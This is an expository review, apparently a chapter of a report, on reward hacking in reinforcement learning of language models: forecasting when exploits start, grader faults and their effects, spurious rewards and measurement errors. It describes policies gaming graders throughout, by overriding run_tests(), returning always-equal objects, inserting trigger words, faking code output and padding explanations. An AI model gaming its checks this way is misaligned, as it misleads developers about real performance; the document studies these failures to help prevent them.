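### Why identical runs have different onsets

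CHERRL's main results come from one run per setting, and exploitation could have started at a noticeably different point in a repeat with the same settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this variation in 325 training runs on programming problems from LeetCode. The runs covered 33 combinations of model, problem order and other settings, which the researchers call recipes.

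In most of the runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the policy's code but didn't show the function. The policy could write its own run_tests(), and code that passed it earned full reward even if that code failed the real tests. Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit this loophole. If a run never reaches that level, they use its last step as the onset.

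Their definition also counts an answer as exploitation if it passes the real tests but includes a run_tests() that would accept worthless code. Such an answer earns the same reward from either set of tests, so it adds nothing to the gap between the two curves. The onset can therefore come before the curves show half the answers failing the real tests.

Chance affects the onset because early exploits are rare and training amplifies the ones that occur. A standard run generated 256 answers per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. If one answer in 1,000 exploits the loophole at first, each step has a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit, and about one run in 13 will have none in its first ten steps. Because training is group-relative, it also matters which problem the exploit appears on. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a distribution of onsets for each recipe instead of a single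 step.

They also found that the starting rate of exploitation doesn't determine its onset. One policy exploited the loophole more often than another before training but took longer to reach 50%. This qualifies the result from Prime Intellect, whose word experiment kept the model and the task the same.

### Simulating a run before training

SimHack, the simulator, doesn't contain a language model. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that the policy answers correctly, exploits the loophole, or does neither. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting values by sampling from the untrained policy. Each simulated step then works as follows:

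1. The simulator selects the problems that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws the outcomes of the answers at random from the stored probabilities.
3. It converts the outcomes into group-relative rewards.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch, since exploiting one problem can make exploits more likely on others.

The researchers fit the strength of these effects to real reference runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onsets.

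The main test used SimHack, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to predict the onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model. There were ten real runs for each of eight recipes. SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because hardly any run reached the threshold before training ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

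Beating five real runs is less impressive than it sounds, because the test puts those runs at a disadvantage. Deng and colleagues split the ten runs of each recipe at random, using five to predict the onset and five to check the prediction. If one half averages above the mean of all ten, the other averages equally far below it, so the halves are twice as far from each other as from the overall mean. A predictor that knew the overall mean would therefore have half the error of the five runs. This is only approximately true of medians, but SimHack's error was about half, roughly as low as this test allows.

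SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. In predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, its loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs. A developer who wants to stop training before exploitation takes over needs this early estimate more than the median onset.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves a lot of compute when a developer has many recipes to compare. But estimating the starting probabilities required 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers, which is roughly how many 20 standard runs of the larger model generate. SimHack also needs reference runs on the same pool of problems and a reliable way to label exploits, so it can't predict when an unidentified exploit will start.

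### Problem order and answers per problem

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen different orderings of the same training problems. They selected four promising orders of their own design and trained real policies with them. On average, exploitation began 96.6% later than with four baseline orders, so if the baselines averaged 100 steps, the selected orders would average about 197.

The baseline is an average over four orders: random, easiest problems first, problems most prone to exploitation first, and those same problems last. The figure therefore isn't the delay relative to a random order. Nearly half of the answers can exploit the loophole before the onset, so the figure also doesn't mean that policies trained almost twice as long "without hacking", as the paper's abstract puts it. The researchers tested only the designs that SimHack favoured, so the result doesn't separate the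 simulator's contribution from their own skill in designing orders. Across all eight orders, though, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first than under many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, where few correct answers compete with exploits. The way group-relative training calculates rewards supports this explanation. In these runs, code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either set of tests. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem compile and only one, an exploit, earns the extra 3. Its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If seven other answers solve the problem correctly, the exploit's reward is only 1 standard deviation above average, and training reinforces the correct answers just as strongly.

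Using more answers per problem also made exploitation start earlier. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, increasing the number of answers per problem from 16 to 64 raises the chance of at least one exploit in a step from 23% to 64%. But each step then uses four times as many answers, so exploitation that starts after fewer steps doesn't necessarily start after fewer answers.

### Questioning the policy about faulty solutions

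SimHack makes its forecast before training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to forecast during training when exploitation would start, by questioning the policy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let the policy return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so it passed every comparison with the right answer.

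The onset rule requires at least 25% of answers to be exploits at two consecutive checks, which happened around step 164. The pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at 49% near step 100, and it later fell to 12%. The true score therefore began to fall about 60 steps before the onset, and a developer who waited for the onset would have missed the best checkpoint. The rule counts an answer as an exploit only if it fails nearly all the complete tests. Before such answers became common, the policy wrote more and more solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

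At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the policy a fixed set of faulty solutions that pass the incomplete tests. They asked it whether each one solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two language models graded the replies. The share of solutions for which the policy answered all three questions well rose above 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before the onset of exploitation.

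This share helped predict later exploitation even while exploitation was rare. Among checkpoints with less than 5% exploitation, those with a low share averaged 5% exploitation 20 steps later, while those with a high share averaged 37%. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the share and the exploitation rate both rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high share is probably a later one. The researchers compared checkpoints with similar exploitation rates, but not checkpoints from the same step. They also call the 35% threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead needs testing on new runs. The method also requires examples of faulty solutions, which a developer has only for known loopholes.

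EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits while they were still too rare to observe reliably. The early estimates were too low by as much as five orders of magnitude, but the types of exploit that would emerge could be correctly predicted from the trend in the estimates. The test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, a task the researchers consider too easy.

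A policy can also stop exploiting a loophole without losing the ability to. Around step 180, when 40% of answers were exploits, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the policy to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 3%, but the policy's replies about the faulty solutions hardly changed. When they restored the incomplete tests 80 steps later, exploitation reached 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time.

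## Faulty graders that did harm and faulty graders that did not

In the previous section, one small fault in the grader was often enough to spoil a run. Other researchers have trained policies on graders with much higher error rates and seen almost no harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two current accounts of how faulty graders affect training. In the first, training tolerates a grader's false positives (credit for wrong answers), and any exploitation comes from the starting model. In the second, training amplifies even a trace of exploitation. Experiments that change only the grader's fault help explain how both can be right.

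### A task with a computable true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true score, so the study needs no stand-in for it. A set of access-control rules determines whether an AI agent may carry out a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and the destination. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the rules allowed or blocked the request. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check every combination.

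A group of features is a sufficient reason if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would leave the decision unsettled. Precision (P) is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall (R) is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features, only three of which belonged to a minimal reason. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, so it scored 0.55.

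The score is based on exact knowledge of which features matter, but it relies on a phrase-matching program to detect which ones an explanation mentions. The researchers audited that program with a language model rather than with people.

Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 0.731 on rule sets it had not trained on. After 150 steps with the exact grader, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. In the other runs, the policy trained against a grader with one deliberate fault while the exact grader scored every answer in parallel. Final scores come from 96 held-out requests and have a standard error of about 0.02.

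### Four patterns

One faulty grader checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so citing nearly every feature earned full marks. The learned reward reached 0.940 on held-out requests while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true score fell to 0.639. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a length check would have missed this change, although it would have caught the one in the medical runs. A grader that measured only recall led to the same padding, with a learned reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

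**Saturation.** Another grader checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so the learned reward reached 1.000 almost at once. When all eight answers to a prompt earn 1, group-relative training has no differences to learn from. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score drifted to 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. The two scores ended as far apart as in the padding run, although the policy had hardly learned anything.

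In the third case, dilution, the grader made random mistakes about which features an explanation cited. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each feature, the true score ended at 0.821. With a 15% chance it ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, and with a 30% chance at 0.641. The learned reward ended below the true score, so the training curves understated how good the policies were. At 15% and 30%, though, the policies were still about as bad as the padded ones.

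Three faulty graders did no clear harm. They gave wrong scores but mostly ranked answers correctly, much like the grader with a constant offset in the first section. One used an outdated rule set with one rule missing. Its scores ended more than 0.3 below the true ones, yet its policies reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. A coarse grader, which couldn't tell related features apart, produced a policy with a true score of 0.844. Its second run reached only 0.806, too low to fit the researchers' prediction of no harm. The third grader used a language model to identify the cited features. It gave the starting policy 0.884 instead of 0.731, so the researchers expected exploitation, but the policy ended with a true score of 0.865.

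### Predicting the pattern from the grader

Arunkumar and colleagues tested each grader on explanations with known true scores. For each of 60 requests, they wrote explanations that cited the right features, half of the right features, all ten features, no features, or only irrelevant features. They also wrote one that stated the wrong decision. They computed two quantities from each grader's scores.

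Selection error is how often the grader gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, counting a tie as half an error. An exact grader has a selection error of 0, and a grader that flips a coin has a selection error of 0.5. The sign of the average error in the grader's scores shows whether they tend to be too high (an optimistic grader) or too low (a pessimistic one). Both can be measured without a policy. A short pilot run then shows how often all the answers in a group earn the same reward, in which case the group provides nothing to learn from.

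| Fault in the grader | Selection error | Average error | Steps without signal, of 150 | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 11 and 24 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68 and 51 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Random mistakes, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
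| Random mistakes, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 and 0 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random mistakes, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16 and 4 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9 and 12 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

In these runs, graders with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm. Among the others, optimistic graders led to padding and pessimistic ones to dilution, except that training stalled when the rewards were nearly always tied.

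The researchers also fitted a formula for the damage, which they define as the average final score with the exact grader (0.871) minus the run's own final score:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first padding run, 82 of the 150 steps had a signal, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the grader that checked only the decision, the formula gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158.

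The selection errors in the table come from an audit made after these runs finished, so the formula describes these results rather than predicting them. A second set of runs tested its predictions.

The sign is also weaker evidence than the two values of β suggest. It depends on which answers the researchers test. The language-model judge was pessimistic on the prepared explanations but optimistic on the policy's own. The only pessimistic graders with a high selection error made random mistakes, so comparing optimistic and pessimistic graders largely means comparing systematic and random errors. A grader that systematically gives good answers low scores might do more harm than the lower β implies.

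### The damage was smaller in a second set of runs

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program for different hardware and tested eight more configurations, including a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The four patterns reappeared. Training with the grader that ignored irrelevant features did harm in all ten new runs, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven of them.

The damage was much smaller in the new runs, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In the first new configuration, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for this grader, but the actual figure was 0.084. For the grader that checked only the decision, it predicted 0.389, and the actual figure was 0.033. The cause is still unknown, though the researchers ruled out several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights.

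"Damage" counts missed improvement as well as decline. In the original runs, 0.140 of the 0.218 damage was improvement that the exact grader produced and the faulty one didn't. In the new runs closest to the original settings, policies trained with the exact grader ended about 0.07 lower than before, and the padded policies about 0.06 higher. About half of the discrepancy therefore comes from the lower scores of the policies trained with the exact grader.

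The learned reward exceeded the true score of the padded policies by 0.14 to 0.31 in every configuration, even where training had done hardly any damage. The gap reliably showed that the grader scored these answers too high, but not how much damage training on that grader had done.

Random mistakes at a 15% rate also did less damage in two new runs (0.018 and 0.012) than they did originally (about 0.2). The optimizer matters a lot too. With an early version of the training program that did not limit the size of each update, 15% noise drove the true score down to 0.083, and one run with the exact grader fell to 0.401. Those figures come from only eight requests each, but drops that large are unlikely to be chance. A falling true score can therefore come from unstable training even when the grader has no faults.

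Even a computed true score can hide padding. The researchers tested the policies on five real rule sets, whose minimal reasons are often only one or two features. The padded policy still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any policy tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. Reporting precision and recall separately revealed the padding.

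### Cheap graders for medical, legal and financial answers

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* ("verifier" means grader). They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, and the largest also on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Both data sets come with rubrics. Twelve language models served as training graders, and three stronger ones (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) supplied the reference scores.

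The training graders' agreement with the reference graders, measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall on the rubric's criteria), poorly predicted which would train the best policy. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them both scored 0.34. GPT-OSS-20B (0.78) and Qwen3 Next 80B (0.65) produced policies scoring 0.28 and 0.29. Across all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement that the best grader did. Grading 1,000 medical answers with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers didn't train any policy with a reference grader, so they can't say whether the expensive graders would have produced better ones.

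Very weak graders could harm training. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, and its scores had almost no rank correlation with those of the reference graders. The smallest policy collapsed when trained with this grader. Its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and its score on hard questions fell from 0.08 to 0.03. The 4-billion-parameter policy also ended below its starting score, but the largest policy improved from 0.16 to 0.21.

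A second failure is still unexplained. Every policy trained with Qwen3 8B as the grader ended below its starting score, and the largest policy fell from 0.16 to 0.08. This was one of the worst outcomes in the study, yet Qwen3 8B's agreement score (F1) was 0.76, the same as that of Gemma 4 26B, which produced one of the best.

The evidence for robustness comes mostly from the largest policy. Training with 11 of the 12 graders raised its score on a mixture of hard and easier medical questions. For the smallest policy, only three of the 11 graders tested raised the score on the mixture, although nine raised it on the hard questions alone. The smallest policy must therefore have become worse at the easier questions in most of its runs. Many of these differences are only a few points, and the study has no controlled repeats.

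Even the successful runs can be interpreted differently because their answers grew so long. On PRBench, the average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run, which can distort the scores in ways the next section describes. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues say they can't tell useful detail from padding, and they ran no dedicated test for exploitation. Their reference graders also used the same rubrics as the training graders. The study therefore shows that inexpensive models can apply a rubric well enough to raise the rubric score, but, as in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the answers may have become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

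### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

The case for tolerating bad grading is strongest when the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write short programs. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. At rates up to 20%, the policy's average score late in training was within 1 point of the score with correct grading. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The true loss could be larger, because the experiment used only 90 test problems and a few runs per rate. At 20%, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

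This much noise can do little harm because it weakens the average training signal without changing its direction. Reversing a whole group's grades turns each answer's advantage over the group average into an equal disadvantage. If this happens with probability p, the average training signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. The signal therefore keeps 60% of its strength at 20% noise and falls to zero at 50%.

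*Checking the Checkers* (2026) covers the general case of random errors. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. The training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers.

The effect of a given noise rate depends on what the noise changes. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the policy's best score was 3.6 points lower than with correct grading. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it by only 0.9 points. In the access-control experiments, a 15% chance of a mistake on each of ten features altered about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10). Suppose three features matter, and one explanation cites only those three while another cites them plus five others. The first scores 0.45 higher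 under exact scoring. With 15% noise, its average lead falls to about 0.27, and the noise can reverse their order in any single comparison. These results are compatible with a policy tolerating 20% noise when the noise reverses whole groups.

Systematic errors differ from random ones because they depend on some feature of the answer, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on long sums with decimals. With a correct grader, its two policies went from about 20% to 90% correct, and random errors only slowed this improvement.

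Graders that wrongly rejected correct answers also only delayed learning, even when the errors were systematic. In one run, the grader rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before.

Graders that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm, and the outcome depended on what the policy had to do to trigger the error. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy put the word before its usual working, which was mostly correct, and then stopped improving because every answer earned full reward. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". The policy wrote fake computer code with made-up output, and its true score fell to nearly zero.

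Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average, much as the odds ratio did in the experiments with planted bonuses. This gave four cases:

- A common phrase that accompanied bad answers caused a collapse.
- A common phrase that accompanied good answers caused a plateau.
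- A rare phrase that accompanied good answers could spread along with them and also cause a plateau.
- A rare phrase that accompanied bad answers became rarer still and had no effect.

The overall error rate couldn't distinguish these cases. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the true score levelled off. When the grader accepted wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer errors but the results were worse, probably because it now pushed the policy to err consistently in that direction.

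Most of the contrast between the studies is explained by whether the policy could find the grader's errors and exploit them repeatedly. In the access-control task, the policy already cited about five features per explanation early in training, so it could easily learn to cite a few more. The grader ignored irrelevant features, so adding them was safe, and the policy could do it on every request. A grader that reverses results at random has no pattern for the policy to exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows in theory that errors barely affect training when they fall on answers the starting policy almost never writes. It also proves that some errors help. Mediocre answers can hold a policy back for a long time, so scoring them too low can speed up progress towards better ones.

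The rubric graders in the cheap-grader study probably made both random and systematic errors, but nobody separated them. Random errors alone wouldn't obviously push a policy towards one-token answers. LFM2 24B may have given nearly empty answers too much credit, or the small policy may have drifted towards them because it had no useful signal.

Error patterns are easier to find in advance when the grader is a program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures where each task's tests in a real coding data set accept wrong programs before training, then checks the result against training. Mixing in correct grading, if some is available, also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct grader in one step out of ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse took a correct grader in every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit but learned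 to combine it with correct work, so the faulty grader still accepted every answer.

### An accurate grader that teaches slowly

A true score can also stay flat under a grader that ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that a grader must also separate the rewards of good and bad answers by a wide enough margin. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a grader gives them 0.52, 0.50, 0.495 and 0.485. The order is correct, but each difference is a twentieth of what it should be. If the algorithm doesn't rescale the differences, it will change the policy very little at each step.

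The researchers measured this separation by the variance of the rewards across the policy's answers to a prompt. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The variance depends on the policy as well as the grader, so a grader that works well for one policy may improve another only very slowly.

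The test of this used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a larger reward model supplying the true score. One grader ranked answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.111. Another, trained on the starting policy's own answers, ranked 66% of pairs correctly and had a variance of 0.630. The true score rose much more slowly with the perfect grader than with the less accurate ones. At first, training on some of the imperfect graders raised the true score more than training on the true score itself, because the true score's variance was only 0.256. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, but this figure depends heavily on the perfect grader, which was deliberately given a low variance.

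The advantage of the less accurate graders was temporary. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under an imperfect grader and could start to fall. High variance did not guarantee improvement either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true score did not rise accordingly.

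The learned reward helps to identify the cause of a flat true score. If the grader barely separates the answers, the learned reward also rises slowly. If the model is exploiting the grader, the learned reward rises quickly, at least until it nears its maximum. At that point a developer has to read the answers to distinguish the two causes, because the saturated grader in the access-control task and the grader that accepted "Certainly" both gave nearly everything full marks.

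Standard group-relative training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which partly corrects for low variance. In the example with four answers, this makes the two sets of rewards equivalent. It can't help when all the answers earn exactly the same reward, and when the true differences are tiny, it magnifies any grader noise along with them.

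## Gaps caused by the measurement itself

Faults in the training software or a length limit on answers can make the held-out score fall while the learned reward rises, even if the policy isn't exploiting its grader. A rising held-out score can also mislead. One model gained more than 20 points on a mathematics test after training on effectively random rewards.

### Three faults with the same signature

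*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes three faults that make the training reward rise while the held-out score falls. Only the first is a measurement error.

A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. If the training code and the evaluation code use different templates, the policy is evaluated on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. It may then fail to put its final answer in a box, or write a tool call that the software can't parse. The sign of this problem is a format-error rate that rises at evaluation and is zero in training. If a policy solves 60% of problems, but under the evaluation template the software can't parse a quarter of its answers, right and wrong alike, it scores 45%. The gap can widen during the run, because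 each training step adapts the policy further to the training template.

Verma reports that this fault shows up at step 1, which helps distinguish it from exploitation that spreads gradually. Preparing evaluation prompts with the same code as training prompts fixes it. Verma also recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the finished template with each run's settings, so that a mismatch is easy to find. A related fault lies in the program that extracts the final answer. If it is written to read plain text and the policy writes LaTeX, the reward for correct formatting can reach its maximum while measured accuracy stays at zero.

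The second fault affects agents that use tools. A search agent's transcript alternates between text the policy wrote and text the tools returned. Training should change only the probabilities of the policy's text, so the software needs a mask that excludes the tool text. Without the mask, training also makes the retrieved passages more probable. The policy learns to write such passages itself, and its held-out score drops over the run. Restoring the mask fixes the fault. The held-out score is correct here, since the policy really has become worse, but a better grader wouldn't have helped.

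The third fault is a KL penalty that is too weak, combined with a reference model that the developer never refreshes. The reward rises, the KL divergence from the reference keeps climbing, and the held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma says the policy is gaining reward by exploiting the reward function, so this is ordinary exploitation rather than an alternative to it. Verma suggests a penalty coefficient of at least 0.001 and, if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference, a refresh about every 100 steps. For other algorithms, Verma prefers to keep the original reference and stop training earlier, because refreshing weakens the policy's tie to the starting model. A refresh also resets the measured KL divergence to zero, so a developer who refreshes should also measure divergence from the original model. Without that second measurement, the chart will show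 a small distance even when the policy has moved far from where it started.

The two curves can also describe different models. Developers sometimes generate training answers with a compressed copy of the policy to save time or memory. If the evaluation uses the uncompressed policy, the learned reward and the held-out score are based on different models' answers. In Verma's tests, a copy with 4-bit weights disagreed with the uncompressed policy on 42.8% of tokens and was no faster.

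These diagnoses come from one engineer's runs on one or a few GPUs. They make a good list of things to check, but they don't show how common each fault is.

### Answers cut off by a length limit

In the cheap-grader study by Plesner and colleagues, the finance run with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader had 9% of its answers cut off by the length limit at the start and 96% at the end. The final policy scored 0.38, while policies trained with four other graders scored 0.45 or 0.46. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference judges about as well as those four did, so the cut-off answers are a plausible cause of the low score. But the researchers don't settle the question, and the limit cut off many answers in the other runs too.

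Truncation lowers a score because the missing part often contains what is being graded. In mathematics the final answer comes last, so an unfinished solution usually counts as wrong. An answer scored with a rubric loses credit for every criterion it would have met after the cutoff. Suppose a policy is right on 60% of the problems it finishes, and unfinished answers count as wrong. If the length limit cuts off 5% of answers, the policy scores 57%. If answers grow longer and the limit cuts off 40%, it scores 36%, though it may be as good at solving the problems as before.

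In the finance run, training used the same limit as evaluation, so the grader scored unfinished answers too. The two curves separate if evaluation has a shorter limit than training, or if the training grader fails to detect a missing ending that the reference judge detects.

To check whether the length limit caused a fall in score, a developer can record the share of unfinished answers at every checkpoint, then rerun the affected prompts with a much higher limit. If the score recovers, the limit caused the fall. Scoring only the finished answers takes less compute but is biased, since long answers tend to come from hard problems. The share of unfinished answers puts a bound on this error. With 60% accuracy on finished answers and 5% unfinished, accuracy without a limit must lie between 57% and 62%. With 40% unfinished, it could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, and with 96% unfinished, the score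 is almost useless as a measure of ability.

A recovered score doesn't make the longer answers harmless. If the finished product has the same limit, its users will get the unfinished versions.

### Random rewards that raised the score

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. The model was tested on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scored 49.4% before this training.

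| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the starting model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone (50% for every answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

With random rewards, the learned reward averages about 0.5 at every step, whatever the policy does. A developer who saw the held-out score rise by 21 points could easily conclude that the grader was working, even though its rewards contained no information.

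The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct ones. The effect was also smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American math competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which was released after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

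Part of the gain came from an unusually low starting score. Making the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a separate post by the same team, reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised it by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template substantially lowered the starting score of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from prompting alone.

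### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

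Clipping, a safeguard in group-relative training, could make random rewards strengthen whatever the model already writes with confidence. Once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% from its value when the policy wrote the answers, clipping ignores further changes to it. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and clipping then tends to pull them back towards the permitted range. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, so it gets pulled only upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, so the pulls roughly cancel.

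Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B's confident output is mostly remembered answers. They showed models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Qwen's training data evidently included much of MATH500.

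They then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the policy. This supports the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that random-reward training also raised the LiveMathBench score slightly. Accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests better-organized answers rather than memory.

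In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation, arguing that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They gave random rewards, without clipping, to a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, showed no similar gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that memorized test problems don't explain the effect. The Llama result supports this only weakly, because they say its base model and its teacher both show signs of having seen MATH500. The Llama model also writes long solutions, so some of its gain could come from finishing more of them within the length limit.

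Chen and colleagues make a stronger case against clipping as the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often improved with clipping switched off. Shao and colleagues saw no comparable gain without clipping in 650 steps, but they also found that such runs rise or fall by chance. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less persuasive, because a random signal largely cancels out over many answers, while even a small bias accumulates.

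*Checking the Checkers*, from October 2026, still calls the cause an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates it by training successive pretraining checkpoints of one model. Early checkpoints barely improved with correct or random rewards, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Some checkpoints from mid-training also reached high accuracy with random rewards, which the study attributes to dormant abilities the model already had.

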